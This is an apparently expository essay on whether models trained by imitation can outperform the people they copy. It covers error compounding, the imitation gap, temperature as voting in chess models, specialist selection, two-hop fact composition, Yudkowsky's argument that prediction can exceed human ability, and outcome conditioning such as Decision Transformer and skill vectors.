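With DAgger, the extra cost is at most about $uT\varepsilon$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the situations that came up during training, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the source takes over immediately afterwards. If the source can always recover at a cost of 2, a 1% error rate over 100 steps adds about 2 plus the constant. If some mistakes are beyond recovery, $u$ can be as large as 100 and the advantage disappears. DAgger also needs someone available to label the situations the learner reaches, which a driving instructor can do but the people who wrote a billion web pages cannot. The labels are still the source's own choices, so the method can bring a learner closer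 to its source but is not designed to surpass it.

Researchers took the quadratic bound as a reason to prefer interactive methods like DAgger until *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) revised the analysis. Earlier theory mostly assumed that the learner minimises the number of wrong actions. Foster and colleagues analysed the logarithmic loss, which language models already use. The log probabilities of the steps in a demonstration add up to the log probability of the whole demonstration, so training fits whole sequences rather than isolated actions. An error rate of 1% *per step* means a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 steps. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of departing from its source anywhere in the task, then even scoring zero whenever it departs lowers its average score by at most 1 point out of 100.

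Their guarantee for a source that always acts the same way in the same situation is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{shortfall}\le\frac{8B\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $B$ is the largest total reward that the task offers, $n$ is the number of demonstrations and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the learner can choose from. Take a 100-step task worth up to 1 point per step, a learner with 1,000 candidate policies, and 10,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the learner falls short of its source by at most about 0.85 points out of 100. The earlier analysis has another factor of $T$, here 100, which would make the guarantee nearly worthless. Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds for a given error rate per step, but with the logarithmic loss and enough demonstrations that rate can be much lower in a long task than people had assumed.

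It is less clear that this guarantee helps when the source is a person. The guarantee requires that the learner's candidates include the source's exact policy, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do. It also requires a source with no randomness, but people vary from one occasion to the next, and a crowd varies even more. Foster and colleagues prove that for a random source that can earn reward at every step, the number of demonstrations must grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if the learner can ask the source questions along the way. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with the task's length, but the sources were programs trained by reinforcement learning rather than people.

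Errors can also grow with length when a model cannot represent its source exactly, which must be the case for a language model trained on text from millions of authors. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compare the trained model with the closest match to the source that the learner could have picked. They measure how far each model's distribution over whole sequences is from the source's. In bad cases, the trained model's distance is larger by a factor that grows at least in proportion to sequence length, so about a hundredfold for 100 words, ignoring constants. They prove that no loss computed word by word avoids this. A different kind of estimator would, but it takes an impractical amount of computation.

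Imitation is harder still for robots, because their actions are continuous quantities, such as the angle of a joint, and a learner is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie report in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) that this error can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the learner's policy is smooth and deterministic, even in a system where disturbances die away by themselves. An error that grew by 10% per step, for example, would be nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. In their simulation of a deliberately hard case, applying no control at all worked better than any policy learned from the demonstrations. Committing to several actions at a time helps, as does a wider spread of demonstrations, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines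 both.

### Acting on what the learner cannot see

More demonstrations would not help a learner whose teacher acted on information the learner lacks. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the learner's the imitation gap. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. Door 1 opens only with a fixed code and is worth 1 point. The other three need no code. One, chosen at random each time, is worth 2 points, and opening either of the others loses the agent 2 points. The teacher knows which door is worth 2 points and always opens it immediately.

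The learner sees a teacher who opens doors 2, 3 and 4 equally often, for no reason the learner can see, and never touches door 1. Its best imitation is to pick one of those three doors at random, which earns $(2-2-2)/3=-2/3$ on average. An agent without the teacher's knowledge could have earned 1 point every time by learning the code. The imitator therefore does worse than the teacher, and worse than it could have done by ignoring the teacher.

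Weihs and colleagues prove that, for anything the learner can observe, the best imitator averages the teacher's actions over all the hidden situations that fit the observation. Averaging the policies of two chess players only averages their scores, because each player's moves are as good when the model plays them as when the player does. But the teacher's choice of door is good only in the situation it was meant for, so an imitator that mixes the choices does worse than the teacher.

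An imitator can also waste time. In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end, and can see only a short distance. Suppose each end is 10 steps away and the agent can see one step ahead. A teacher who knows where the goal is takes 10 steps. A sensible agent without that knowledge walks towards one end and turns round if it sees that the goal isn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The imitator has seen the teacher go left half the time and right half the time, so it moves left or right at random until it can see one of the ends. On average, that takes 81 steps, and reaching the goal takes another 10.

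These are toy problems, but the same thing can happen with records of people. When a surgeon adjusts how hard they push an instrument according to the resistance they feel, the changes in force may look random on video.

The imitation gap also complicates starting with imitation and improving from there. In the door example, Weihs and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning works worse after imitation than from scratch, because the agent first has to unlearn its habit of opening the free doors and then find the code by chance. Their method imitates the teacher only where the learner's observations are enough to predict the teacher's actions, and learns from reward elsewhere.

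### The robot that imitates only the failures

A learner may also see everything its source sees and still be physically unable to act the same way. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over in a way nearly indistinguishable from the person's. We would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does.

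We can treat each attempt as having one of three outcomes: fast success, slow success or collapse. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05, in that order. If the robot fails with probability $q$, its probabilities are 0, $1-q$ and $q$. The KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, so it gives two measures of how far the robot is from the person.

With the robot first, every outcome that the robot produces counts against it according to how rarely the person produces it:

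$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{robot}\,\|\,\text{person})=(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0}+q\log\frac{q}{0.05}$$

This divergence is infinite if the robot ever succeeds slowly. If the robot always fails, the first term drops out and the divergence is $\log 20$, or about 3.0, so failing every time is the best imitation by this measure.

Ordinary training minimises the divergence with the person first, because the loss is an average over what the source did:

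$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{robot})=0.95\log\frac{0.95}{0}+0.05\log\frac{0.05}{q}$$

The robot never succeeds quickly, so this divergence is infinite whatever $q$ is and cannot rank the robot's options. In practice, a model usually gives every outcome at least a tiny probability. If the probability of a fast success is fixed at one in a million, the divergence becomes finite for most policies, and always failing again has the lowest divergence.

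| Robot's policy | KL(robot‖person) | KL(person‖robot) | KL(person‖robot) with a one-in-a-million chance of fast success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knocks the blocks over every time | 3.0 | infinite | 12.93 |
| Stacks slowly 95% of the time, otherwise knocks them over | infinite | infinite | 13.08 |
| Stacks slowly every time | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The difference between 12.93 and 13.08 is small, but training would still push the robot towards failing. The result also doesn't depend on the person never stacking slowly. If the person took 10 seconds in one attempt out of a thousand and still failed in 5% of attempts, the best imitation by either measure would be to fail about 98% of the time.

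This is a thought experiment, and a real robot might behave differently, depending on how its training handled motions it could not reproduce. Engineers would also notice if a robot only knocked over blocks. The example still counts against the common argument that imitation is safe because a copy will never do anything its source wouldn't do. Christiano argues that nobody can guarantee this for a system that cannot match its source exactly, or should want to, because the useful behaviour here is one the person never shows. He thinks the sensible response is to maximise something after all, such as a person's rating of how well the robot's actions achieve what was intended.

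### Premises open to denial

Compounding errors, hidden information and physical limits all make an imitator perform worse than the people it copies, so none of them offers a way to do better than those people. Showing that an imitator can do better requires rejecting a premise of the argument, and the arithmetic of averages is not a promising one to reject.

The argument assumes that an imitator reproduces the distribution of its data. That is true of a perfectly trained model that samples at temperature 1, but developers can sample at a lower temperature. The model may also do something that no source did in situations missing from the data.

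The data are, almost by definition, a mixture of the sources' behaviour. But the limit on an imitator's performance holds only if that mixture is the same in every situation, and people tend to write about what they know, so the mixture varies by topic. Some researchers also object to describing a model as a copy, arguing that predicting what people will write can take more ability than writing it.

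One could also argue that the data reveal more than expressed competence. A record shows only what a person did, but a learner might infer from it what they were trying to do, or how they were reasoning, and then do it better.

Finally, the conclusion applies only to systems trained by imitation alone. A chess program that also learns from the results of its own games can play better than the people it copied, even if every premise is true.

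## How copying many people can beat each of them

Abreu and colleagues describe three ways for a model to beat its best source when an assumption behind the ceiling proof fails. It can cancel out its sources' errors, select the source who knows the subject, or combine knowledge that different sources hold. (They call these skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization.)

### Cancelling errors

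The two chess players each find the best move 60% of the time and otherwise make different mistakes. A model that copies both gives the best move a probability of 60% and each mistake 20%, so lowering the temperature makes it choose the best move more often. If both players instead made the same mistake 60% of the time and found the best move the other 40%, lowering the temperature would make the model choose the mistake more often.

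| Temperature | Chance of the best move if the players err differently | Chance of the best move if they share a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 82% | 31% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 1.7% |
| approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

At a temperature near zero, the model gives the most common answer in its data, so lowering the temperature amounts to holding a vote. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats its best source at a low enough temperature if, and only if, always giving the most common answer would beat that source.

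A model can answer correctly even when most of the people it copies are wrong. Suppose ten specialists answer questions with 20 possible answers each, and each specialist is always right in one field and guesses at random in the other nine. On a test with equal parts of every field, each scores 14.5%. In their combined data, the right answer to any question also has a share of 14.5%, but each wrong answer has only 4.5%, so a model trained on that data gets everything right at a very low temperature. A copy of just one person can beat that person in the same way. If a player knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one instead, the random moves are rarely the same, and a low temperature removes them.

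A crowd's average skill can be misleading, because a model's success in copying it depends on how people's choices are split in each situation. Suppose that in half of all positions 90% of players find the best move, while in the other half only 30% find it and the other 70% all make the same mistake. The average player finds the best move 60% of the time. A model sampled at a very low temperature picks the most common move, so it is right in the first half of positions and wrong in the second, for 50% overall, compared with 60% at temperature 1.

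### What happened in chess

Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small for a language model. They applied the rating caps to a Lichess database of about a billion games played between January and October 2023.

The researchers rated each model by having it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, a strong chess program. They had estimated the levels' Lichess ratings at about 1550, 1840 and 2140 by having them play against bots that imitate human players. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

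At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, though Zhang and colleagues put the 1000-cap model at roughly 1450 elsewhere in the paper. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap. No model beat its cap without a low temperature, as their proof predicts.

They also looked at where the improvement came from, using 100 games that the model with the lowest cap had played against the weakest Stockfish level. In each position, they used Stockfish to compare the quality of the model's low-temperature choices with that of moves the model might have made at temperature 1.

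| Temperature | Model plays Stockfish's first choice | Model plays one of Stockfish's top three | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 22.6% | 44.0% | 37.8% |
| 0.75 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 38.8% |
| 0.001 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 40.0% |

The average gain was only about two percentage points per position, but Zhang and colleagues found that it came mostly from large gains in relatively few positions. They interpret this to mean that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways. A vote removes many of those blunders, and avoiding a few of them can decide a game. The effect is still much weaker than in the example of two players. Even at the lowest temperature, the model played Stockfish's first choice less than a third of the time, so in most positions the crowd's favourite was a different move.

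Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed to improve on its players because its data were not diverse enough. On their account, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with added random errors, but the difference between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players is not just random error. To check their explanation, they sampled a million games from each dataset and selected positions with more than 100 recorded moves, about 2,700 to 3,200 positions per dataset. They measured how varied the players' choices were in each position, using entropy adjusted for the number of legal moves. Variety fell as the rating cap rose, which fits their explanation.

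This is fairly weak evidence, though. The measurement covers openings and endgames but little of the middle of the game, where positions rarely recur and many blunders presumably happen. Lower entropy is also ambiguous, because stronger players may choose the same moves either because more of them find the best move or because they share mistakes, which a vote would not remove. And a small model that never sees the board might stop improving at a rating of around 1500 regardless of which games it learns from. A simulation in the same paper supports the general point about diversity more directly. Five artificial experts labelled data with errors of adjustable size, and the trained model beat the best of them when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low.

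Abreu and colleagues also tested error-cancelling in a setting where they controlled who knew what. They built a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and other things, with about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. They invented all of it, so a model could not have learned the facts beforehand. Simulated experts then wrote paragraphs about the entities. Each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and had a randomly chosen false belief in place of each of the others. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, a model that always gave its most probable answer got over 80% right. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. For any given fact, about 20 experts know the truth and the other 80 hold many different false beliefs, so the truth is usually the most common belief.

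In the chess paper, Zhang and colleagues also tested several language models, with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, on questions about Wikipedia passages. Lower temperatures improved the scores, which suggests that language models also have noise worth removing. But the test did not compare the models with the people who wrote their training text, so it doesn't show whether the models beat any of them.

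### When people make the same mistake

People often make the same mistakes because they read the same textbooks and repeat the same rumours. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) compared random errors with shared ones. He trained models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The wrong solutions contained random errors in one dataset and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another. The largest of his main models, with 86 million parameters, was then tested on new problems, always writing its most probable next character. It solved 52.8% correctly after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rules.

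Krestnikov points out that splitting the wrong answers could produce this gap by itself, since the correct answer can then rank first without becoming more probable. So he also compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution his error generator could have written for the problem. A perfect copy of the data would give the correct solution 50% of the total. With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave it 59.0%. With the false rules, the model gave it 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions had equal length, so it essentially did not favor the correct solution.

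The 59% appeared before anyone lowered the temperature, so training itself seems to have removed some of the random errors, perhaps because errors that follow no pattern are hard to learn. In that case the model beats the average of its data by copying it imperfectly. The effect is small. It did not appear in the smaller models with the same data, and in similar tests of models with up to 3 billion parameters, the figure for the correct solution was about 55% to 57%. Krestnikov also withdrew two experiments that he had once thought explained the effect, after finding that they measured the splitting of wrong answers instead.

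When the false rule was more common than the truth, Krestnikov's models usually followed it. They preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons when 60% of solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were false. He also took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and replaced names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Models trained on an equal mixture of true and altered paragraphs preferred the true one in only 46% to 49% of new pairs, about what guessing would give. For one false rule in mathematics, the models' preference did shift toward the truth, for reasons he could not establish, so models don't always adopt a consistent error. His models are also far smaller than commercial ones. Still, the results agree with the arithmetic of voting, which can't correct an error that most people share.

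### Selecting the right specialist

A model can sometimes avoid a common misconception if the people who know better write most of the text on the subject. Abreu and colleagues state a condition for this in the case of two experts, $a$ and $b$. Write $r_x(f_a)$ for the average reward that expert $a$ earns on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ for the probability that an answer to $x$ in the data comes from $a$. If a model that samples at temperature 1 is to beat both experts, then, on average over the test questions,

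$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{test}}}\Big[\big(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b)\big)\big(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x)\big)\Big]>0$$

This is their Theorem 2.1. Each product is positive when the better expert on a question also writes more of the answers to it. If both experts write equally about everything, the second bracket is zero, and the mixture result applies again.

Suppose that a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 50% of the time in the other's. On a test with equal parts of both, each scores 70%. If each writes 90% of the text in their own field, a model that samples at temperature 1 scores

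$$0.9\times 0.9+0.1\times 0.5=0.86$$

in both fields, so it beats each of them by 16 points without any change of temperature. In this symmetrical case, any share above one half would be enough to beat them. A lower temperature could improve on 86%, depending on the kind of mistakes the specialists make. If they slip at random, the model can get everything right. If the lawyer is always wrong about the same tenth of legal questions, and likewise for the cryptographer, the model stops at 90%.

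The condition in the theorem is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose Ann scores 90% in law and 80% in cryptography, Ben scores 50% and 85%, and each writes 70% of the text in the field where they do better. The average in the theorem is then 0.09, which is positive. But the model scores 78% in law and 83.5% in cryptography, or about 81% overall, which is below Ann's average of 85%. Ben still writes 30% of the legal text, and his errors there lower the model's score more than his small advantage in cryptography raises it.

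To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided their invented facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of all the facts, and knew more about some areas than others. The researchers varied how closely the experts kept to what they knew when they wrote. Accuracy rose as experts kept closer to their own areas, and with enough experts it was nearly perfect. But the experiment probably doesn't isolate selection. As the paper describes it, the experts' false beliefs were still random substitutions, so they would also tend to cancel out. A stricter test would give all the non-experts the same false belief.

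In real text the condition probably holds for some subjects and fails for others. Few people without legal training write about the finer points of contract law, but during a health scare, amateurs may well write more than doctors do. Where the condition fails, a model would need to recognise which sources deserve trust, and there is some evidence that language models do this unreliably. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested models on prompts containing conflicting claims from a government registry and from social media accounts. Repeating a less credible source could be enough to make models favour it over a more credible one. Instructions to consider credibility and repetition reduced this bias in Google's Gemma models but did not remove it. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), none of the models tested consistently trusted the reliable source when two sources disagreed, and GPT-4o often favoured whichever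 came last. Both tests used documents in a prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about what a model learns from conflicting training data.

### Combining what different people know

Sometimes no single specialist knows enough to answer a question. Suppose one person knows who wrote a film's screenplay and another knows which awards that writer won. Neither can say which awards the film's screenwriter won, but someone who had learned both facts could.

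Abreu and colleagues tested this in their invented world, where each simulated expert knew one area and made no mistakes about it. They trained a billion-parameter language model on 6 million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-step examples that a single expert could have written. Each test question needed one fact from one expert and a second fact from another.

| Method | Accuracy on questions that need two experts |
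|---|---|
| Guessing by simple shortcuts, such as the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training with all 80,000 two-step examples | 34% |
| The same, with more varied wording for the single facts | 37% |
| Writing down the linking name before the answer | over 60% |

The model recalled the individual facts almost perfectly, so the difficulty was combining them. When it writes down the linking name, each step needs only one expert's knowledge. This turns the problem into selection, which Abreu and colleagues had already found easier.

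They argue that a model should learn to combine facts when that is simpler than memorising the answers. Memorising requires one stored entry for every two-step example, while combining requires one for every single fact, plus a fixed amount of storage for the procedure that links them. With enough two-step examples, a learner biased toward simple solutions should therefore learn to combine. Their experiment used 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so combining should have been simpler unless the linking procedure was very large. The accuracy of 34% suggests that real training is only loosely biased toward simple solutions.

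Other experiments have produced even worse results. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught four language models, including GPT-4o, facts about fictional people. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned each fact, and when asked where Russ's spouse was born, they usually answered correctly if they could write out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. They succeeded if both facts had appeared in the same training document, or if one was a real fact from the model's original training.

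A result in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) may explain the difference from the 34%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on artificial facts, only some of which appeared in two-step examples. The model learned to answer new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such examples. If it had seen the second fact only on its own, it stayed near chance however long it was trained. In those cases, its earlier layers found the linking entity, but its later layers had not learned to use it to look up the second fact. In Abreu's experiment, a fact that one expert knew could appear in that expert's own two-step examples and then help with a question that crossed fields. In the experiment with Russ and Hay, the second facts in the test questions had never appeared in any two-step example.

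Changing the model's design can help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues got it to answer all the types of two-step question by running the same layers twice. But Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, found that success can depend on what the model is trained to predict. They studied questions whose linking entity appeared in no two-step training example. Two versions of their own design answered almost all of these questions when trained to predict only the answers. When they trained these versions to predict every word, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then declined.

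Experiments with natural text give little reason to think that more of it would quickly solve the problem. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from a public text collection. The prompt contained all the necessary facts in seven short sentences about when three people were born and who shared a birth year with whom. The best models answered correctly about 50% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also included 500 tokens of background text.

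A language model can also answer a question about real facts correctly without combining those facts. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it might say "United States" simply because her name and that country often appear together. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have occurred together in training.

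### Which standard each route meets

Two of the three chess models outperform the best contributor's play as shown in the data, which meets the second of the five standards for exceeding a source. The third standard, outperforming those players at their best, remains untested because the players' ratings came from ordinary online games.

On a broad test, selection could let a model that draws on both specialists beat each of them even at their best, because a lawyer who is rested and has plenty of time still doesn't know much cryptography. The model would not necessarily beat the two working together, who would score 90%, compared with 86% for the model that samples at temperature 1.

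Combining knowledge lets the model answer questions that none of its sources could answer alone. This seems the most impressive way to beat them, although experts who know nothing about a question are easy to beat, and on these tests even guessing by shortcuts would do it. The experts could have answered every question by sharing what they knew, while the model answered only 34% without a written step.

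| Standard | Cancelling errors | Selecting specialists | Combining knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average contributor | Met in chess | Met in simulations | Met in simulations |
| The best contributor as shown in the data | Met in chess for two models out of three | Met in simulations, on tests that span several fields | Met in simulations, on questions that need two experts |
| That contributor at their best | Not tested | Plausible where people lack knowledge rather than time | Plausible for the same reason |
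| All contributors working together | Not tested | Not shown | Not met in the experiments |
| Anything no person has done | Not shown | Not shown | Possible if nobody has yet put the facts together, but not shown |

A model would produce something new if it connected two facts from separate literatures that nobody had connected before. Abreu and colleagues state that their framework does not capture "skill discovery", which means acquiring a skill that none of the sources has.

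## Whether predicting people takes more ability than they have

The ceiling argument treats a model of human text as a copy of the people who wrote it. But training rewards the model for predicting their words, and predicting someone's words can be much harder than writing them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used this difference to argue that human ability sets no limit on language models such as OpenAI's GPT series. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a researcher best known for his warnings about advanced AI. His argument has four steps:

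1. Training lowers the loss whenever a model gives more probability to the word that actually comes next, and it covers every kind of text on the internet.
2. Some of this text records the outcomes of processes that are harder to predict than to carry out.
3. A model with exactly the authors' ability would predict such text badly, so more ability would still lower its loss.
4. The task therefore does not stop at human ability.

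Yudkowsky went further, saying he would be surprised if models trained to predict people ended up thinking as people do, because that task is different from being a human, and harder.

### Text that is easier to write than to predict

A hash is a short code computed from a piece of text by a procedure that is quick to run but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page lists hashes, each followed by the password it came from. Whoever made the page chose each password and then computed its hash, but a model has to reverse the hash to predict the password. Yudkowsky's other example is a list that gives the product of two primes before the primes themselves. Anyone can choose 89 and 97 and multiply them, but a model that reads 8,633 has to factor it to predict 89.

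The arithmetic of the ceiling argument still holds for these lists. The right password follows every hash, so the author appears to crack hashes without fail, and a perfect imitator would only match that record. But the author can't crack hashes, so the data show an ability that no source has, and the argument's premise that data show only the sources' expressed competence is false here. The teacher who knew which of four doors was worth 2 points also acted on a fact hidden from the learner. That learner had no way to work out the fact, but a hash usually contains enough information to identify the password, given enough computing power.

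Predicting ordinary text can also take more ability than writing it. The results section of a scientific paper reports what an experiment found, and a news story reports what happened that day. The writers could observe these outcomes, but a model has to predict them from the earlier text. A writer may also have spent days on a paragraph that the model must predict with a fixed amount of computation per word.

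Yudkowsky's example of human error is less convincing. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play their mistakes on stage without being prone to them herself. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who replied to the post, pointed out that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to go through the process that produces it. For example, a pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will write that 52 minus 38 is 26. A model can predict this by learning the faulty rule, without knowing that the right answer is 14. Kulveit thought predicting someone's random errors would be more like predicting lottery numbers.

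### What a difficult task says about the model

Kulveit accepted that the task has no cap at human level. His main objection was that people and models both have limited resources, so they have to use their computation where it reduces prediction error most. Some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and we can infer very little about their abilities from how hard that is.

The incentive to learn a rare, difficult skill can be weak. Suppose one word in ten million is a password that follows its hash, and a model that can't crack the hash must guess among 500 million equally likely passwords. Its loss on that word is about 20, the natural logarithm of 500 million, so learning to crack hashes would lower its average loss by about 0.000002. Raising the probability of every correct word by 0.01% of its value would lower the average loss by 0.0001, fifty times as much. Training may therefore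 never teach a model to predict the rare, difficult cases on which Yudkowsky's argument is clearest.

Christiano made a similar point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, which in some sense is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program can win 33% of its games by choosing at random, so we can't infer that a trained program with the same win rate has any of the ability that perfect play requires. More generally, we can't infer a model's ability from the difficulty of a task if the model is far from perfect at it. This doesn't refute any of the four steps, and Christiano agreed that a language model would become much smarter than a human in the limit.

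In the Alignment Forum discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he was answering people who thought a model trained to imitate human text could never become smarter than the people who wrote it. One commenter had met skilled Google engineers who held this view until they heard the hash example. Kulveit agreed that the view was wrong, but thought it made little sense to rank the task of predicting text against that of being a human. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number, which hardly anyone could memorise, but this doesn't make it more capable than a person overall.

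Language models were already better than people at next-token prediction well before this exchange. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token in random passages from the web. They were right 29% of the time, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help much.

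But these models were not better than people at writing. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people wrote more coherently than GPT-2, even though it probably predicted text better than they did. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, including details that don't affect whether the text makes sense. The models' lead in prediction also narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, so some of it may reflect people's unfamiliarity with how the models divide text. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may predict better than people because they store more general knowledge, and that a good next-token predictor could still be poor at planning.

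### Predicting people by copying their steps

The training task also doesn't determine how a model performs it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares this to evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though a person doing a sum is thinking about neither. It also describes Anthropic's research into how its Claude model predicts where a line of text will break. The model tracked its position in the line with helix-shaped curves in a six-dimensional space and compared positions by rotating them, which no writer consciously does.

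Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what people would say, or *via* predicting it. He suggested comparing the model's answers when it predicts how a news story turns out with its answers when it predicts a person reasoning step by step about how the story will turn out. If the second method gives better answers, much of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that people take, and those steps work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He thought each approach was better in some ways, but that copying people's steps was more useful for most economically valuable work. The experiment by Abreu and colleagues supports this view, since their model answered far more two-step questions when it wrote down the linking name first.

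A model that reasons by copying human steps thinks somewhat as people do, which is a problem for Yudkowsky's stronger conclusion but compatible with the weaker one. Christiano expected copying to become almost useless for a sufficiently good predictor, but he expected AI to transform the world well before any model became that good.

A commenter called titotal raised a different difficulty, using the example of an extremely advanced GPT trained on every human chess game and no computer games. The model might need a brilliant understanding of chess to predict Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player in history, on his best day. But when asked for a move, it would give the one Carlsen was likely to play, and the chess engine Stockfish would easily beat it. This refutes the idea that whatever ability a predictor uses will automatically show in what it writes. Similarly, when Yudkowsky's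 actress plays someone's mistakes, the audience sees only the mistakes. The chess model could still have more ability than its moves show, in which case the practical problem is how to elicit it.

### Asking for a winner

One way is to change what the model predicts. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, observed that text often gives an outcome before the events that led to it. If the training data give the winner of each chess game before the moves, a user can write that White wins and let the model continue. He thought a good enough predictor would then play at a superhuman level.

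Bayes' rule shows what this does to a perfect predictor. In a position $s$, the probability of a move $a$ given that the player goes on to win is

$$P(a\mid s,\text{win})=\frac{P(a\mid s)\;P(\text{win}\mid s,a)}{P(\text{win}\mid s)}$$

Suppose that players find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise all make the same mistake. If they win 70% of games after the best move and 40% after the mistake, conditioning on a win raises the probability of the best move from 40% to about 54%. Sampling at a low temperature would then select the best move nearly every time, whereas without the conditioning it would select the mistake. Information about outcomes can therefore correct an error that most people share, which voting can't do, but only if the difference in win rates is large enough. If the players won 60% of games after the best move and 50% after the mistake, conditioning on a win would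 raise the probability of the best move to only 44%, and sampling at a low temperature would still select the mistake.

The formula's winning percentages come from games in which people made all the later moves. If a brilliant move works only with a follow-up that no human finds, the people who tried it mostly lost, so conditioning on a win makes the move *less* likely. Conditioning could probably make a model stronger than the players it learned from, but the formula gives little reason to expect it to reach Stockfish's level. Titotal similarly replied to Shlomi that the model would still be matching patterns in human games.

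*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) turned conditioning into a general method. The model learns from recorded attempts at a task, each labelled at every step with the total reward still to come. A user specifies a desired total, and the model predicts the actions that would go with that total. On Atari games and several other tasks, it matched or beat the leading methods of the time for learning from a fixed set of records.

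Asking a model trained on human data for a high score can lead it to imitate people who were lucky rather than skilled. Suppose half the people in the data take a safe option worth 50 points, while the other half take a gamble that pays 100 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Only gamblers score 100, so a model asked for 100 points will gamble every time and average 10, though the safe option would have earned it 50.

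A model may also estimate skill without any label. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two small models on 16 million Lichess games as plain text, with no ratings. He trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to tell players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model and 69.3% on a copy with random parameters. Estimating skill helps a model predict moves because strong and weak players continue the same game differently.

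Karvonen also averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 by weak ones, then subtracted one average from the other. He could add the resulting "skill vector" to the model's activity as it played, or subtract it. He derived a second vector from the probe. The models played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of Stockfish, which he estimated at a rating of roughly 1300.

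| Model and starting position | Wins, unchanged | Wins, skill vector added | Wins, skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

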